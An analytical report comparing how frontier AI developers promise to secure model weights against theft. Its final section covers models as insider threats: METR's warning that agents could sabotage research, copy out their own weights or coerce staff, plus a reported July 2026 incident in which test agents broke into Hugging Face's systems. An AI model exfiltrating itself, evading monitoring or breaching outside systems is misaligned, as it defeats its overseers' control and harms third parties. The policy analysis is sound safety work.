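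The first company to automate its own research would also get little use from the comparison, since no similar model would exist. A theft would matter most at that point, which weakens the objection. But Google could still call its security adequate for some other reason.

A developer that is afraid to move alone could promise to reach SL4 by a certain date if named rivals made the same promise, which would give them a reason to agree. Google came closest to this in version 2.0, when it wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on others. It didn't name those companies or promise to act if they did. When it published that version, Google DeepMind called on developers to work faster towards common industry standards. Such standards could solve the problem, but until they exist, Google has little reason under its own framework to go first.

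### What do the Gemini reports show?

Google reports test results for its Gemini models in model cards and longer safety reports. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the four areas that have security levels in version 3.0 of the framework: weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research.

Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the CCL, according to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted on the website ConductAtlas. The newer model had stronger cyber abilities.

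When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google has to assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, but reaching the threshold doesn't trigger a recommended security level. Most plans will centre on the framework's protections, but if Google thinks the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it can adjust the alert threshold instead. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card, Google says it continues "to deploy mitigations in this domain", but an outsider can't tell from this which attackers would fail to steal the model.

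Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that Google was initially limiting the model to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to avoid misuse by hackers, and voluntarily giving the US government early access. Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

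The restricted release doesn't prove that Argon reached the cyber CCL, because Google can limit access to any model it is unsure about. If a model like Argon did reach the CCL, Google would recommend Level 2+ security, which isn't designed to stop the well-resourced states that Google thinks might want to steal it.

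## What do other developers promise?

Among the other large developers, Microsoft makes the clearest security promise, which is to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. xAI lists more attackers but no longer claims that its security would stop any of them. Meta doesn't say which attackers it means to stop, and for its most dangerous models it promises only as much security as is commercially practicable. Meta also has rules for open releases, in which the developer publishes the model's weights and so needs to guard them only until publication.

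### Meta's exception for cost

In April 2026, Meta replaced its first policy, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the new policy, a model is High if deploying it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties. It is Critical if developing it could already do so, or if the model would be the deciding factor in such an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk. The table compares the new security text with the 2025 text, which METR quotes.

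| Risk level | Security in 2025 | Security in 2026 | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Access for a few experts, and protection against hacking or exfiltration as far as feasible and practicable | "Heightened" access controls against tampering or exfiltration, as far as feasible and practicable | 2025: stop development. 2026: develop with safeguards |
| High | Access for a core research team, and protection against hacking or exfiltration | "Heightened" access controls, and protection against tampering or exfiltration | 2025: do not release. 2026: deploy with safeguards |
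| Moderate or lower | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model | Depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model | 2025: release. 2026: deploy |

Both versions use the same full qualifier, "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It applies only at the Critical level, so Meta hedges most about its most dangerous models. The allowance for technical feasibility is reasonable, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build SL5. The allowance for commercial practicability is harder to defend, because a measure that worked but delayed a product might count as impracticable. Meta defines neither phrase. Google also weighs security against harm to innovation, but it does so when choosing a security level, which it then publishes.

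The exception may matter less than it seems, because Meta also says it will continue developing a Critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If the security it could afford left a serious risk of theft, Meta should stop development under that rule. But Meta doesn't say how likely a theft would have to be, and its own executives make the judgement.

Meta has also stopped specifying how few people may have access, and "heightened" controls could mean almost any tightening. It probably made this change because the 2026 version lets development of a Critical model continue. In 2025, Meta had said it would stop developing such a model, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, so few people would have needed access. Yet Meta concedes in the 2026 version that strict limits on access are "functionally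 incompatible with continued active development" when it can't otherwise reduce a model's risk. It doesn't explain how its researchers would then develop the safeguards that would let the work resume.

The new version is stronger in other respects. A model used to cross a threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now it need only contribute substantially, so the stricter security should apply to more models. Meta has also added tampering to the threats it covers. It promises baseline controls against internal and external attackers for the frontier models it releases, and an overview of how it secures model weights in the report that accompanies each release. Outsiders could learn more from those reports than from the framework, though Meta may redact them.

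Meta's phrase "internal and external" is no more specific than OpenAI's wording. When Meta considers who might misuse a model, it distinguishes states from other groups and skilled people from unskilled ones. It could describe potential thieves in the same way.

### xAI: more attackers, a weaker claim

In December 2025, xAI (2025) repeated the claim from its August framework that its security was "sufficient to prevent" the theft of critical model information by "a motivated non-state actor". Read literally, this covers theft by organised criminals, the ten or so strongest non-state groups that Anthropic exempted from ASL-3, and any xAI engineer who isn't working for a government.

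xAI gave comparatively little evidence. It listed encryption of the weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. SL3 requires all of these and much more, such as a second independent layer of defence. xAI may have had the rest, but it didn't say so.

xAI (2026) dropped the claim in a new version that took effect on 30 June. The company now promises to maintain a documented "Security Goal", which it will review at least once a year. The goal will identify the attackers that xAI's security is designed to protect against, including sophisticated non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored attackers.

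The list is broader than Anthropic's was under ASL-3, but it is hard to tell what xAI has promised, because a defence designed with states in mind may not be able to stop them. xAI also doesn't say how determined a state it means, or that it will publish the Security Goal. The old claim was probably too strong for the evidence, so dropping it may have been more honest, but it also left outsiders with no stated result to hold the company to.

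The new version is more specific about outside standards. xAI says it based its security on NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements for organisations that handle sensitive but unclassified US government information. It supports this with SOC 2 Type II evaluations. Neither standard deals specifically with the theft of model weights.

xAI doesn't link its security to what a model can do. The thresholds it published in December 2025 concern how a model behaves with its safeguards on. One of them was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, answered half of them, and its developer added a filter that brought the rate down to one in 50. Heron would pass, but a thief would get the model without the filter. A test of this kind can help a developer decide whether to release a model,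 but it can't show how well the weights need guarding.

In both versions of its framework, xAI makes an unusual promise to take measures against the large-scale distillation of a model's reasoning. Anthropic also made a promise on distillation for ASL-2 models but removed it in 2024.

### Microsoft: criminals and insiders

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's later document, rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk. Microsoft promises that models rated high will have security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". These are roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. Microsoft says it uses RAND's levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights, but it doesn't say which level it aims for.

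It gives three examples of what a high-risk model requires:

- **Restricted access.** For the most capable models, only the core research, safety and security teams can reach the weights.
- **Layered defence.** Microsoft encrypts the weights and uses several layers of controls, so that one can fail without exposing the model.
- **Simulated theft.** Testers, from outside the company where appropriate, act as realistic attackers and try to steal the weights.

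The third is the most useful, since it tests whether the defences work. Microsoft doesn't promise to publish the results.

Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft doesn't exempt employees who have access to the weights, although "most" may apply to insiders as well as to criminals. But its three examples would do little to stop these employees from stealing a model. An engineer on Heron's core research team would already have passed the access controls, and encryption doesn't keep out someone authorized to use the weights. None of the examples specifically limits how much the engineer could copy.

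Microsoft says that security practices for critical models still need work. It will "likely" require hardened workstations that log what their users do, and physical limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND includes such physical limits at SL4. Microsoft doesn't say which attackers these measures should stop, even though a model can count as critical if it helps well-resourced experts carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. An intelligence service would have an obvious use for such a model. Microsoft's text on critical models is unchanged from its 2025 version, so its list of measures is still tentative a year later.

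Microsoft also operates the infrastructure on which it trains and runs its models, so it can set controls for the buildings, the servers and the model together. A developer that rents computing has to rely partly on its cloud provider. Microsoft still faces insider risk from the staff who run its cloud, and a flaw in the cloud software could also expose the model.

Microsoft still commits to pausing both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, until protections improve. Anthropic no longer has a fixed rule like this, and the latest version of Google's framework doesn't mention a hold. It is less clear that poor security alone would trigger Microsoft's pause, because the company decides whether protections are sufficient by checking that the model's capabilities now rate as low or medium. A filter can lower that rating, but better security can't, because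 it doesn't change what the model does when someone uses it. However, Microsoft bases the level of security on the model's rating before safeguards, which is closer to the capabilities a thief would get.

In 2025, Microsoft promised to repeat its full assessment of a model at least every six months. Since February 2026, it has promised to do so only after a material change to the risk, although it still runs a lighter screening test every six months. A model's security depends on its rating in the full assessment, so a missed change could leave the model with too little protection.

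### Six other frameworks

Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic have also published frameworks. The table draws on METR's excerpts and its count of what each framework contains. "Not in excerpt" means only that METR doesn't quote such a passage.

| Developer | Does it name an attacker? | Does it name an outside standard? | Does security rise with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Only "a malicious actor" | Yes, FIPS 140-2 for managing encryption keys | Yes, at a capability threshold |
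| NVIDIA | Not in excerpt | Not in excerpt | Partly: fewer people get access once a model shows frontier capabilities |
| Cohere | Insiders, and outside threats in general | Not in excerpt | No capability threshold |
| G42 | Yes, including criminals, terrorists and states | Not in excerpt | Yes, over four levels |
| Naver | No weight security | No weight security | No weight security |
| Magic | Yes, non-state attackers and "eventually" states | Yes, RAND's report on model weights | Yes, once a model is proficient in a dangerous area |

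G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, makes the most ambitious promise. Even its second security level is meant to make theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups "highly unlikely". Its third level should resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal the weights or key algorithmic secrets. This goes beyond what Anthropic required under ASL-3 and would probably correspond to SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale. The fourth level is supposed to be the maximum, but its goal is almost the same as the third's and doesn't mention algorithmic secrets. The wording of these goals alone is no evidence that G42's security is better than Microsoft's.

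Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, says its controls will make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and, later, for states. It applies them only once it sees evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, so a thief could steal the model before the controls are in place.

Amazon runs its own cloud, as Microsoft does, and describes its controls in more technical detail than most. Staff need hardware security tokens and membership of particular groups to work with model data. Amazon also says that its servers have "confidential computing properties", and RAND includes confidential computing at SL4. SL4 requires much more than that, so this doesn't show that Amazon meets it. The phrase is also too vague to show how well the AI chips themselves protect the weights.

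METR's list from December 2025 doesn't include the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot or the French developer Mistral, though any of them may have published a framework since. All five are known for models whose weights anyone can download. For such models, a rule about when to publish the weights matters more than a standard for guarding them. The list covers only companies, so it also leaves out the framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute.

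### How does Meta decide whether to publish weights?

A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, so it has to find the model's dangers through testing beforehand. It still has to protect the weights until it decides to publish them, because a thief could release them without its consent.

Meta treats publishing a model's weights as one of several kinds of deployment, alongside internal use and release within its own products. For all of them, it decides whether to deploy after testing the model and estimating the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, though another passage of Meta's framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Meta has no separate approval step for publishing weights, even though this is the only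 kind of deployment it can't reverse.

However, Meta tests a model differently if it is considering an open release. It gives the model extra training in the dangerous subject to find out how capable an outsider could make it, and it assumes that attackers can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Suppose the developer of Heron follows the same rules. Heron solves 70% in its best category, so the developer would rate it moderate or lower for a hosted service. After extra training in hacking, Heron solves 80%, so the developer would provisionally rate it High for an open release and couldn't publish the weights until it had run harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network.

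If Heron remained High after those tests, its developer probably could not publish the weights and still follow Meta's rules. The safeguards would have to bring the risk down to moderate, but anyone with the weights can train away refusals and run the model without filters. In biology, for example, Meta wants a model above the moderate level to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one test of dangerous requests, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meeting those thresholds is little evidence of how a retrained copy would behave. Applied strictly, Meta's rules seem to prevent it from ever publishing the weights of a High model, though Meta doesn't say so outright.

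Outsiders may have little chance to object before Meta releases a model. Meta promises to publish its safety report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could mean afterwards. If a criticism arrived a week after release, Meta could still act on it if the model were hosted, but people would already have copies of an open model.

Open releases also affect the security of closed models at other companies. When Microsoft rates a model, it may consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with open-weight models. A dangerous open release could therefore lower Microsoft's rating of a similar model and the level of security required for it. This is sensible if the two models have the same abilities, but Microsoft's model would get too little protection if it were more capable in some way that the company's tests missed.

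Meta's testing leaves a similar gap for its closed models. The rating that decides how well Meta must guard a model depends partly on how Meta plans to deploy it. For a closed model, Meta says it "may" include extra training in its tests, but in cybersecurity it commits to this only if outsiders will be able to retrain the model. A thief could retrain a stolen copy regardless of how Meta planned to deploy the model. Under Meta's framework, Heron's developer could choose the hosted service and guard the weights as if Heron were rated moderate, even though its own tests had shown that a thief could make Heron more dangerous. Meta could close this gap by basing the security of every model on the test it uses for open releases.

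## How do the frameworks compare, and is any of them strict enough?

Security promises are easiest to compare when they are applied to the same model. The table shows which attackers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would each aim to keep out if they had each trained Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, and found that it could materially help a novice make a known biological weapon. Anthropic's row combines its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with its separate roadmap.

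| Developer | Attackers to stop | Is it a commitment? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers and untargeted state campaigns, but not employees with access to the weights | To a level of effort: protections at least as rigorous as in February 2026 | At all times |
| OpenAI | "External and internal adversaries" | Yes, to sixteen practices, but not to a result | During development and after release |
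| Google DeepMind | Professional hackers looking for easy targets, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | No, it is a recommendation to the industry | During development and after release, once Google judges that the model has reached the threshold |
| Meta | Internal and external attackers | Yes, to "heightened" access controls and protection against theft | Once Meta has rated the model High, including before release |
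| xAI | Sophisticated non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored attackers | Only to keep a documented goal that names them | At all times, whatever the model can do |

All five developers start securing the weights before release. But OpenAI, Google and Meta require the stricter measures only after they find that a model is dangerous, and a thief could take the weights before then. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies some measures earlier.

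Now suppose that Heron can also do much of the work of an AI research team.

| Developer | Attackers to stop | Is it a commitment? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Same as for weapons (until February 2026, also state-level attackers for the most powerful research models) | To a level of effort, with stronger security as a public goal | At all times |
| OpenAI | Same general wording as for weapons | Yes, to the same practices, plus a halt at full automation until OpenAI has specified a stricter standard | During development and after release |
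| Google DeepMind | Criminal groups and insiders (SL3) if the model has greatly sped up research, and most standard state operations (SL4) if it can replace a research team | No, and Google says the whole field must take on SL4 | Same as for weapons |
| Meta | Nobody in particular (AI research had no threshold of its own in 2025) | Nothing specific to research | Depends on the model's rating for other dangers |
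| xAI | Same list as for weapons | Same documented goal | At all times |

None of these companies both names states as attackers and promises to stop them. Google names them at SL4 but only recommends that level. xAI also names them but promises only to have a goal of stopping them. OpenAI makes the firmest promise, which is to halt development of a fully automated researcher until a standard exists. It hasn't said which attackers that standard would have to stop.

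Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the one framework that did both for the most powerful research models, though it allowed an exception if rivals were less careful.

Other companies don't fill the gap. G42 aims to resist state-backed theft, but according to METR, G42's framework covers only biological threats and cyberattacks. METR's summary shows that six of the twelve frameworks treat AI research as a danger in its own right: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. In 2025, Meta considered AI research only for how it might enhance a model's other abilities.

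### What do the ratings measure?

Several groups have scored the companies on their promises, and the results were mostly poor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did the most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for the research organisation SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises its decisions.

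Under these criteria, a company should state how much risk it will accept and then pair a measure of danger with a measure of control. For theft, it might require the chance of a criminal group stealing Heron to be under 1% a year if Heron raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task above some figure. Nobody has published anything like this. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate.

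Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Inexperience is therefore a weak excuse for much of the shortfall, since other companies have already written down better practices.

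The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and a framework that combined the best existing practices would score 54%. Security is only one part of risk treatment, alongside safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so a framework's overall score may not reflect the strength of its security standard.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

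An older study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looked at security promises more directly. It covered the original 2023 signatories and companies that signed later, sixteen in all. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

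Three of the indicators concerned the security of model weights: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. Companies averaged 17% on these, their lowest score on any commitment, compared with 53% across all the indicators. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the 17% in the abstract.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-risk programme.

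| Developer | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Weight-security indicators met by end of 2024, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2 of 3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 1 of 3 (implied by the average) |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 0 of 3 |
| xAI | D | F | Did not sign |

The zeros look worse than they are, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent but secret defences would get the same score as one with none. Wang and colleagues point out that companies had not promised to publish this information, and that publishing all of it could help attackers. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own. Meta's main models at the time were open-weight, so it had no weights left to guard once it had released them.

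Still, secrecy doesn't fully explain the result. At least one company had disclosed each of the three measures, apparently without thinking that this put its weights at risk, so others could have disclosed the same.

The grades for frameworks have a different problem, because they measure what a company has written rather than what it does. A developer could raise its score by adding a paragraph about insiders without changing anything on its servers. Google could have the best security of the five and still get a C. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it.

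The basis for the grades isn't always clear, either. Anthropic got the highest framework grade four months after dropping its fixed obligation to pause, a change the institute urged it to reverse. Z.ai and Alibaba haven't published safety frameworks, but each got a D- in that category, largely because Chinese regulation covers some of the same issues. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That indicator affects the overall grade but not the one for frameworks.

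In both framework ratings, Anthropic is ahead and every developer falls well short. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts did the grading.

Ratings are more useful for tracking changes in a company's promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear justification. They also warned that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry at once. An outsider can establish both points from the published text alone. Whether the required security is strong enough is a separate question that depends on who would want to steal the model.

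### Is it enough to stop criminals?

Security that stops criminal groups and insiders may be enough for a model that helps novices make known weapons, because the main danger is that a copy spreads, not that a state uses it.

Critics of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard partly accepted this in May 2025, but worried that someone might steal such a model for another reason. For instance, a company might steal Heron for its skill at writing software and then fail to guard its copy. If many people then obtained the weights, some would probably find better ways to draw out the model's knowledge of biology.

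Developers' frameworks base the level of security on a model's most dangerous ability, but a thief chooses a model for its most valuable one. A model only just over the weapons threshold could still be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, so security that is adequate against people who want a weapon may be too weak to stop someone stealing the model for its commercial value.

The critics also doubted that a standard could exempt insiders and still stop criminals, who commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. If ASL-3 doesn't have to withstand an engineer with access to the weights, it may not withstand someone who has hacked that engineer's laptop. Anthropic's requirement that two people approve access reduces this risk, but the exemption removes much of the pressure to make such controls strong.

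Something like SL3, with no exemption for insider threats, seems about right for models that reach the weapons threshold. Microsoft's commitment for high-risk models comes close to this standard. Google's Level 2+ does too, but Google only recommends it.

Automated AI research is different because states have the most to gain from it. A state that stole such a model could use copies of it, along with its own chips and researchers, to develop the next one. The theft would be dangerous even if the state never shared the weights, and the state might take fewer precautions than the original developer. The critics therefore thought that protection against non-state thieves was far too weak for this ability.

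Critics also pointed to the distance between thresholds, since a security standard has to suffice from the threshold that triggers it until the next standard applies. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, ASL-3 had to suffice from when a model could do an entry-level researcher's job until one could dramatically accelerate AI progress. One critic guessed that the weaker model might make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 until a model made it about five times as fast. Nobody can measure these speedups precisely, and the guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

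OpenAI's thresholds have a similar gap, and in this case the upper figure is official. A model reaches Critical in self-improvement if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months, or if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist. If Heron made OpenAI's research four times as fast but still needed human scientists to direct it, it could remain at High, under the same sixteen practices as a model that works like a mid-career engineer.

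The requirement for several months of faster progress adds a further delay, during which the weights would be on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI describes the superhuman-scientist test as a leading indicator, meant to catch the model earlier, but the company would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

Google raises its recommendation in two steps, which shortens the gap. But in the 2025 text that METR quotes, SL4 applies only once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A model that could replace most of a team would still need only SL3. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite based its research threshold on AI doubling the rate of progress, a definition the company clarified in April. That is probably a better threshold than a fivefold speed-up, but crossing it no longer triggers a fixed level of security.

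The critics proposed requiring protection against state-level attackers at Anthropic's lower research threshold. This seems broadly right, because a model that speeds up research even twofold would be very valuable to a state that is behind. None of the five frameworks requires this protection, so by this test none is strict enough for automated research, unless one of the arguments for accepting weaker security is sound.

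### What would stronger security cost?

The most practical of these arguments is that strong security slows research. Locks and guards are fairly cheap, but other measures disrupt work much more, such as having a randomly chosen colleague read every command before a researcher can do anything unusual with the weights, or cutting an office off from the internet. Researchers who try dozens of small experiments a day would lose time on each one.

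Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI temporarily slowed testing when it tightened its controls in August 2026. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its requirements slow model releases. But much of the August delay came from moving existing work to new systems, which a company has to do only once. OpenAI was also mainly trying to contain its models, so the episode gives only a rough idea of how much protection against a state would slow a company's work.

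Whether isolation is worth the delay depends largely on how far ahead the developer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolation slows Heron's developer by 20%, or 2.4 months of progress over a year, and cuts the chance that a rival state steals Heron that year from 40% to 10%. If the state is 12 months behind, a theft wipes out a 12-month lead, so isolation saves an average of 3.6 months (30% of 12), which is more than the delay. If the state is only 6 months behind, isolation saves 1.8 months, and the developer would keep more of its lead by working without isolation and accepting the higher risk of theft.

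This calculation counts only the developer's lead, so it leaves out what the state might do with Heron, such as launch cyberattacks or carelessly train a more dangerous successor. It also counts any slowdown as a loss, though the developer might use some of that time to make the model safer. But it also leaves out a risk of isolating research, which is that domestic competitors that don't do so might overtake the developer.

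A company is also badly placed to weigh security against research speed for everyone. It bears nearly all of the burden of slower research, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so even an honest company would tend to choose less security than the public would want. The slowdown is therefore a good reason to look for less disruptive forms of isolation and to test them before they are needed, as Anthropic has begun to do, but a weaker reason to let each company set its own level of security.

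### Can one company stop a state?

Another argument is that a promise to stop a leading state would be empty, because no company can do it alone. RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of reach is some evidence for this. But RAND's experts disagreed widely about the top levels, so expert opinion is least reliable on the levels that matter most.

But the argument is about SL5, and weaker security can still be useful. A developer at SL4 would stop most of a leading state's standard operations and force it to use one of its few top-priority ones. The state might well do so for a model that automates research, but it would need more time and run a greater risk of discovery, and the developer could improve its defences in the meantime.

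Because a developer can't guarantee that a state's attack will fail, it could also limit its promise to steps within its control. It could commit to reaching SL4 before it trains a model past a certain point, and to asking its government for help with the rest. If it can't reach SL4 in time, it has to choose between stopping and accepting the risk. Frameworks used to specify that choice in advance, and most of the disagreement about adequacy is about whether they should.

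Some argue that pausing is pointless because a less secure competitor will soon build the same model, or somebody will release one openly. If the competitor is three months behind, a pause may provide about three months in which there is no such model to steal. That is a short time, but it could be enough to finish a security upgrade already under way. The pause is worth less if the competitor then takes the lead with worse security, so a company could reasonably decide either to pause or to continue.

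The reply to this argument is stronger when a company uses it to justify a weak standard than when it uses it to justify continuing. The company can set out in its framework the measures that would keep the risk acceptable if every developer took them, and say separately that it is falling short because others are. Anthropic now does roughly this with its recommendations to the industry. Google also makes recommendations, but it lets a comparison with other developers count as adequate security, which makes the shortfall harder to see.

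### Does a stolen model lose its value?

Some people think theft matters less when progress is fast, because a stolen model soon goes out of date. This is plausibly true of the model's commercial value, since few customers would pay much for last year's model if this year's is better and costs about the same.

The argument fails for weapons, because the danger doesn't depend on having the newest model. If Heron can guide a novice through making a pathogen today, a stolen copy could still do so in five years, when the chips to run it will probably be cheaper. Only better defences, such as faster vaccines or stricter checks on orders of DNA, would make the copy less dangerous.

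The argument is partly right for AI research. Suppose a state is 12 months behind when it steals Heron. Three months later the developer has a better model, so the stolen copy is three months out of date, but without the theft the state would still be about 12 months behind. The copy remains better than anything the state could build until its own work reaches Heron's level. Until then, the copy also speeds up the state's research, which may let the state keep much of what it gained.

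Faster progress shortens the period in which the stolen copy is useful, but makes each month of that period more valuable. If AI research moves four times as fast as before, a three-month gain is worth as much as a one-year gain used to be. An intruder who still has access to the developer's systems can also steal Heron's successor.

A shortage of chips would limit the damage more reliably. A model that replaces researchers is most useful when thousands of copies run at once. A state with a tenth of the developer's computing power could run only about a tenth as many, which might make a fivefold speed-up much smaller. This is a reason to worry less about states with little computing power, but the states with the best hackers may also have plenty of chips.

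The difference between the two dangers also affects how long a developer has to guard old weights. Heron's developer could reasonably relax its protections against rival states once those states have models that are as good at research. It would still have to either delete the weights or keep them away from anyone who might spread them.

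## Do the frameworks treat the model itself as a threat?

The frameworks treat the model itself as a threat only to a limited extent. Developers wrote most of their security requirements to stop people from stealing a copy of a model. But they now also use their models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code and using tools, and many of those agents work inside the company. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has it write and test research code. Heron then has access that an outside thief might spend months trying to get. It has logins, can start jobs on the cluster that stores its own weights, and edits software that will help train its successor.

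METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that agents used this way could sabotage research, copy their own weights off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into supporting them. Some of this could start during training, so tests just before release would come too late. METR argued that developers of powerful AI should have to take strong security measures long before deployment, as researchers who study dangerous pathogens must.

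A model with this kind of access resembles an insider, and several controls against insiders, such as narrow access rights, would hinder it too. Background checks and the threat of losing a job or going to prison wouldn't work on Heron. Requiring a second approver also adds little protection if the approver is another copy of Heron, which is a realistic worry because Anthropic already has Claude help with routine code reviews. But the developer can monitor and stop Heron in ways it couldn't with an employee, by recording everything it does, reading much of its reasoning and switching it off in seconds.

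Limiting how much data a model can send out is one of the better defences against theft, but it does little to stop the model from attacking somebody else. Under RAND's example limit of 1 gigabyte a month, Heron would need a very long time to send out its own weights. But to break into another company's computers, it only has to send instructions, and a gigabyte can hold a vast number of them. The developer would also have to restrict which systems Heron can contact.

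### What the frameworks required before July 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a broader aim than the company has now. It used the word "containment" for the protections Anthropic later called security, and these were supposed to cover a model copying itself out as well as people stealing it. The policy's ASL-3 measures were mostly about human attackers, but some would also have hindered a model, such as letting staff and software reach the weights only through managed interfaces, and dividing up the company's systems so that one break-in couldn't spread far. When Anthropic rewrote the standard in October 2024, it narrowed the goal to preventing theft of the weights.

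The risk from the model itself moved to another part of the policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the 2025 wording, under which Anthropic would develop "an affirmative case" that identified the main risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals" (goals their developer didn't intend) and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The framework now covered the problem but let Anthropic choose any protections, so Anthropic could have made the whole case from evidence that its model behaves well, without promising to contain it.

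Since February 2026 the analysis has gone into the Risk Reports that the policy requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes misalignment in high-stakes settings as its first threat model and lists weight security and sandboxing among the measures that could block a misaligned model. Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" to exist, but that if it did exist, the company's protections would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends much more on the absence of such misalignment than on containment, which seems to be the weaker part of the defence.

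Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security controls separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. For a model rated High, the security controls apply during development, while the safeguards against misalignment are due before deployment. A High model that OpenAI is still testing therefore falls mainly under the security controls, which describe attackers only as "external and internal". That phrase could include a model, but nothing in the sixteen practices listed suggests that OpenAI meant it to.

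Google's framework has a threshold for models that might evade basic oversight, but attaches no security level to it.

### Did the July incidents break any rules?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their cyber abilities. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses in its products to stop high-risk cyber activity.

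Three protections were missing or failed, and OpenAI's frameworks treated each differently.

- **Refusals and filters.** The Preparedness Framework didn't require these during a test. It pushed the other way, since OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse in order to find out how dangerous a model is.

- **Isolation.** OpenAI had this in writing. "Isolated workloads" appears among the sixteen practices, and in May the company had said in its Governance Framework that it runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. But neither document specified how capable a model the sandbox had to hold.

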